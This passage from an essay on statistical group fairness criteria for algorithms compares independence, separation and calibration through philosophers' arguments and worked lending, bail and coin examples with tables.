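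The other example involves no background injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs. A system that maximises lives saved will mostly serve the city, so the group that tends to live there might be ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues think this is unfair because everyone has an equal claim to rescue. They would make survival rates more equal while still considering the total number of lives saved. They admit this example is less decisive than the therapy example.

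Everyone in the flood needs rescue, but only some of the children need the therapy. Loans are more like the therapy, because a loan can harm a borrower who fails to repay it. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) therefore bases the case for independence on two claims: that unjust circumstances caused the gap, and that equal selection rates would at least not harm the already disadvantaged group.

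The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives another reason to care about unjust gaps. She argues that anyone who deals with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice into another area of the victims' lives, as a bank does when it refuses loans to people whom past discrimination left poor. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, such as the harm of giving people loans they cannot repay. Hellman's argument supports smaller gaps in selection rates, but it does not show that the gaps should be zero.

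### Objections to independence

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made three objections to independence. Two are versions of the earlier example of careless selection. An organisation may choose the wrong members of a group out of ignorance, or it may do so deliberately, so that their failure seems to justify discrimination later. The third objection is that equal selection rates for whole groups do not guarantee equal rates for the smaller groups within them.

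In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) reviewed these arguments and those of Hardt and colleagues, and judged the case against independence "rather weak". Dwork's examples show that a model can satisfy independence and still be unfair, but this is also true of the other criteria. For example, a lender can use redlining and keep its scores calibrated, and a rule that rejects everyone satisfies separation. The stronger objection is that independence rules out a perfect predictor, but this counts against independence only if the recorded outcomes are right and the decision ought to reflect the gap between the groups.

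When both conditions hold, separation becomes a natural choice. Hertweck and Heitz argue that it is appropriate when the outcome itself morally justifies treating people differently, even if they are not responsible for that outcome. For example, a hospital may reserve a therapy for patients it will cure, and a bank may refuse a loan to someone too poor to repay it.

### Whom each mistake hurts

A false positive from COMPAS can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. If a city used the same scores to offer people counselling or housing, a false positive would give help to someone at low risk. The higher false positive rate among Black defendants seems unfair in the first case but not in the second, although the scores and outcomes are the same. An auditor therefore needs to know what will happen to the people selected before choosing which error rate to compare.

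Errors can also harm one group more than another. Excessive bail is a heavier burden on people with no savings. The philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness requires decision-makers to give equal weight to the risks and harms of error in every group, and that equal false positive rates are a poor test of this. Suppose a court detains a defendant when the expected harm of release exceeds that of detention. If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally harmful, the threshold is a 50% risk of reoffending. If wrongful detention does twice as much harm in one group, because its members are more likely to lose their jobs and homes, the threshold for that group rises to 67%.

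Long's view justifies different thresholds only when the costs differ. Equalizing false positive rates can require different thresholds even when the costs are the same, as in the earlier lending example, where a shared threshold gave false positive rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A court that tolerates many wrongful detentions to prevent one crime in one group, but few in another, may value the groups' freedom differently. She treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The lending example supports her caution, because the bank gives the two errors equal weight in both groups, yet the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B. If the auditor divides the numbers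 of errors instead of the rates, the ratio is 1 in both groups.

Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) also use this ratio. They argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not. Equal care is a persuasive ideal, but it concerns the decision-maker's reasons, so the auditor can check it more directly by asking how the organisation chose its thresholds and how heavily it weighted each mistake.

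Error rates are still worth reporting despite these arguments. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to prove it. A low true positive rate shows how many people are in this position, but not whether the bank should lower its threshold, buy better data or offer a different kind of loan.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

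Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives the best-known argument that fairness requires calibration within groups and none of the other common criteria. He reasons that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require it. He uses an invented algorithm as his example because real ones are too controversial.

1. Everyone receives a coin at random. Each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads.
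2. Everyone then goes at random into room A or room B. The rooms are the groups.
3. The algorithm predicts how each person's coin will land. It uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and is as accurate as any method could be. Hedden concludes that it treats no one unfairly. Now suppose chance produces the following rooms, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

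| | Score | People | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 |
| Room A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 |
| Room B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Room B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The rooms still differ by almost every measure:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
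| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Calibration within groups holds in this example because it compares only people with the same score. Everyone who scores 0.6 has a coin with a 60% chance of heads, whichever room they are in. The other measures all average over people with different coins, so they depend on how the coins are divided between the rooms. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes in Room A because the coins there are more predictable.

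Hedden considered the objection that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because nobody acts on them. He replied that beliefs can wrong people even without further action, as when someone dismisses a witness because of her race. And even if prizes depended on the predictions, the algorithm would not treat anyone differently because of their room.

He also argued that the coins are not essential. If loan applicants are divided randomly into two rooms, any calibrated algorithm that predicts defaults may violate all the other criteria between the rooms. Injustice may have shaped the applicants' finances, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

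Hedden's positive case for calibration is shorter. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of the outcome in one group and a 40% chance in another, anyone who relies on the score will misjudge one of the groups. He concedes that this argument may support only sufficiency. He also thinks that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and that violations of the other criteria may be evidence of a problem.

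Calibration can conflict with a ban on using group membership. Suppose everyone in room A has an unlabeled coin with a 10% chance of heads, and everyone in room B has an unlabeled coin with a 30% chance. An algorithm that predicts the flips can be calibrated within each room only if its predictions depend on the room. Hedden would be inclined to give up the ban.

The example is a strong argument against defining fairness by any of these statistics. They may still be useful for a bank or a court, where the features and the groups have a history.

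### Real groups and the meaning of a score

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone reply that reasons to care about a model's performance can depend on that history. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. People who use such a model reinforce the injustice that made the group hard to predict.

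This is compatible with Hedden's verdict on the coins. The algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B, but nobody could improve it, and the rooms are not disadvantaged groups. By contrast, a bank that knows little about group B because lenders have long ignored its members can collect more information. Lazar and Stone's condition does not require equal error rates, and it avoids the worst effect of enforcing them, which is to make predictions less accurate for one group without helping the other.

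Lily Hu (2025) challenges the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. A score may be calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, but everyone belongs to many other groups too, and unless the score is perfect, it will be miscalibrated for some of them. In room B, for example, six of the ten people who score 0.6 get heads and four get tails. If they are grouped by result, a score of 0.6 goes with a 100% chance of heads in one group and a 0% chance in the other.

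The objection is weaker in Hedden's example because nobody can identify those two groups before the coins land. In lending, however, more information often separates people with the same score, as income and credit records would have done in the southern district in the earlier redlining example. Hu's argument makes it hard to defend the claim that calibration for two broad groups guarantees that a score means the same thing in both, though a developer can still value calibration as protection against one kind of error.

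Fabian Beigang proposes to compare matched people who are similar in every respect except group membership. Both equalised odds and equal predictive values may then be achievable, because matching removes the differences that produced the conflict. The bank's two districts illustrate this. Recall that the north had 800 applicants from group A and 200 from B, of whom 60% repaid, while the south had 200 from A and 800 from B, of whom 10% repaid. The bank lent only in the north. If an auditor matches 200 people from each group in each district, the results are identical:

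| | All of A | All of B | Matched A | Matched B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96% | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Matching by district correctly shows that the bank treats people from the same district alike, but it hides the problem in this example, which resembled redlining. If discrimination determined where people live, the district is part of what it means to belong to group B in that city. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about sex. An algorithm that favours mathematics graduates may seem to ignore sex, but society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. Beigang's method therefore needs a defensible list of features to match on, and choosing those features is still a moral question.

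Sufficiency has a more modest justification when predictions serve as warnings, because people receive the prediction itself and its value to them depends on what they can learn from it. In an example that Hertweck and Heitz discuss, a rental company warns some customers that a Ferrari would be dangerous for them to drive. Customers who receive the warning should be able to conclude that their risk is higher than that of customers who do not. If the warning indicates a high risk for men but not for women, women cannot use it properly.

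### Base-rate tracking and equal errors

Benjamin Eva's case for base-rate tracking is also about accuracy. He thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier, so the gap between their average scores should match the gap between their base rates. Hedden did not include this condition in his list, but it is satisfied in his coin example too, since the average score and the share of people who get heads are both 0.5 in each room.

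Frederick Schauer's work on generalisations offers a counterexample to Eva's intuition. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items. Most people see this as fair, and might object if only high-risk passengers had to open their bags. The counterexample is strongest against base-rate tracking as a condition on decisions, and Eva's condition is more plausible for risk estimates. An airport could accurately estimate that one group poses a greater risk and still screen everybody, because equal treatment has a value of its own and the burden is small.

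Few of these arguments support equal error distributions. Hedden's fair algorithm also violates this criterion, since false positives make up 15% of room A and 20% of room B, while false negatives make up 5% of room A and 20% of room B. Eva's argument supports equal average errors, a much weaker condition. Equal care gives some support to equal error distributions, because they make the ratio of false positives to false negatives the same in every group. But the 10/10 rule meets that standard and still refuses half the people in group B who would repay, compared with a fifth in group A.

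The criterion is most defensible for numerical assessments where everyone has the same claim to an accurate figure, such as property tax valuations. A homeowner whose valuation is 20% too high is overcharged by about 20%, whatever the home is worth, so percentage error would be the natural measure. No group should face a greater risk of being overcharged than another. Even here, a county could equalise the error distributions by making its good valuations worse, which would help nobody. The moral aim is to reduce the larger errors, and equal distributions are useful mainly as a check on whether any group still has them.

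### Consequences instead of equal rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues would have decision-makers choose between policies by comparing what they do to people. Equal rates then matter only if they lead to better results. In their diabetes example, equal false positive rates would have worsened screening decisions in both groups. The approach requires someone to put a value on each result, including any reduction in inequality, and people will disagree about those values. Parity criteria also contain such judgements, but the judgements are harder to see.

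Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied the best available compromises between a decision-maker's own goals and fairness across groups. Their measure of fairness can compare groups by selection rates, error rates, or how much their members gain or lose from the decisions. It also allows for aims other than equality, such as helping the worst-off group as much as possible or ensuring that every group reaches a minimum.

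Every optimal compromise has been proved to use a separate threshold for each group. The rule usually selects people whose chance of success is above their group's threshold. Under some measures of fairness, however, the best rule for a group selects people *below* its threshold and turns away those most likely to succeed.

A medical example explains this result. Suppose treatment helps a sick patient by 1 unit and harms a healthy one by 1 unit. The hospital gains 1 unit from treating a sick patient and loses half a unit from treating a healthy one. Now suppose one group benefits more on average, and the hospital wants to close the gap by reducing that group's benefit by 0.8 units.

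| Whom the hospital stops treating | Patients' loss | Hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One patient with a 90% chance of being sick | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Four patients with a 60% chance | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The hospital loses less by refusing the patient who most needs treatment. In Wilms and Heitz's simulation with these values, the optimal threshold for one group fell as the fairness requirement became stricter, until the hospital treated everyone in that group. The hospital then began refusing the patients most likely to be sick to reduce the gap further.

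Such rules can be optimal only if a positive decision helps some people and harms others, or if the criterion concerns predictive values. They do not arise when the aim is equal selection rates, and earlier proofs rule them out for equal true positive rates and for equal false positive rates. The theorem does not cover criteria that combine two rates, such as equalised odds. Within these limits, it gives a strong reason to check whom a rule selects when optimising a fairness measure, because a rule can be the best possible compromise mathematically and still be impossible to justify to a patient who is turned away.

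Wilms and Heitz also tested a method from earlier research that trains a model to predict income without being given people's group. When the method reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 percentage points, the model behaved roughly as if it had a different threshold for each group. A developer who objects to separate thresholds therefore cannot avoid them just by removing group membership from the data.

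A bank could satisfy every parity criterion and still leave some complaints unanswered, because they do not involve a comparison between groups. Kathleen Creel and Hellman consider a model that learns from a few chance examples to reject people with a particular name. One lender's arbitrary mistake may not matter much morally, but if all lenders use the same model or data, someone with that name cannot borrow anywhere. Rejected applicants may also be entitled to an explanation, so that they can correct errors or change what they do.

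Another option is to change the institution. Ben Green and Hu argued in 2018 that calling the conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green has since urged reformers to consider the social conditions that make groups differ and the structure of the decisions that turn those differences into harm. For pretrial release, that could mean helping defendants attend court and detaining fewer people, which would reduce the harm from errors in every group.

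Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more. A city could abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions, but it may do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes. Likewise, a government could leave an accurate algorithm alone and address the unfairness through reparations, criminal justice reform or different decision thresholds. This is good advice for a legislature, but a bank cannot change the tax system and still has to decide on its current loan applications.

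### A lending decision under two moral views

The bank's calibrated score is 0.9 for 500 people in group A and 0.1 for the other 500. In group B, it is 0.6 for 200 people and 0.1 for the other 800. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It lends to 90% of the people in A who would repay but only 60% of those in B.

Suppose an investigation finds that the repayment records are accurate and that people in group B have less money because employers excluded them from well-paid jobs for decades. A repaid loan benefits the borrower and the bank by one unit each, and a failed loan harms each of them by one unit.

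Two directors disagree about what the bank owes its applicants. One thinks the bank should assess everyone accurately and by the same standard, and that employers and the government should repair the injustice done to group B. The other, a luck egalitarian, thinks people in group B should not lose opportunities because of discrimination they did not choose.

Since the records are accurate, neither director can defend independence as a correction for bad data. The luck egalitarian can still cite the unjust cause of the gap as a reason to consider policies that give more loans to group B. The table shows four policies for that group. In the last one, the bank buys rent and utility records and uses them to identify 100 people who have a score of 0.1 but actually have a 70% chance of repaying.

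| Policy for group B | Loans | Repaid | Failed | True positive rate | Net gain to borrowers, and to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40 |
| Same selection rate as A | 500 | 150 | 350 | 75% | −200 |
| Same true positive rate as A | 800 | 180 | 620 | 90% | −440 |
| Threshold of 0.5 with better records | 300 | 190 | 110 | 95% | 80 |

Both directors should reject the two policies that match group A's rates by lending to more people who score 0.1, because these policies break the common standard and leave group B worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing. Both should prefer the better records, as long as they cost little, because they raise group B's true positive rate above group A's without a separate threshold.

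The directors disagree about whether the records are worth their price. The bank gains 40 units from the extra loans, so it would lose 20 if the records cost 60. The director who cares about accuracy can accept the existing score, which is calibrated and applies one standard to everyone. The luck egalitarian can reply that the borrowers gain another 40 units, and that without the records 70 creditworthy people will suffer for an injustice they did not cause. On that view, the bank should buy the records or ask the government to share the cost.

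They would also monitor different statistics. The first director would check calibration within each group and look for useful features that the model ignores. This director would not worry that the predictive values with the better records are 90% in group A and 63% in group B, because that gap comes from how far people are above the threshold. The luck egalitarian would monitor the true positive rates, and would treat a return to 90% and 60% as a reason to look for more data or redesign the loans. Both directors could accept that the bank's selection rates would still be 50% and 30%, but the luck egalitarian would regard that gap as evidence of an injustice that someone else has to repair.

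The disagreement becomes sharper if the bank writes off failed loans, so they no longer harm borrowers. Equal selection rates would then help group B at the bank's expense, and the luck egalitarian could support them if the bank can afford the loss. The other director would still object that the bank would lend to 300 people in group B with a score of 0.1 but refuse everyone in group A with that score.

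The two directors might disagree less if the investigation had found that clerks recorded late payments by group B as defaults but overlooked them in group A. Both would want to correct the records first. If that were impossible and good evidence showed that the groups repay equally often, even the director who cares only about accuracy would have a reason to equalise selection rates for the time being, because a score calibrated to false records is not accurate.
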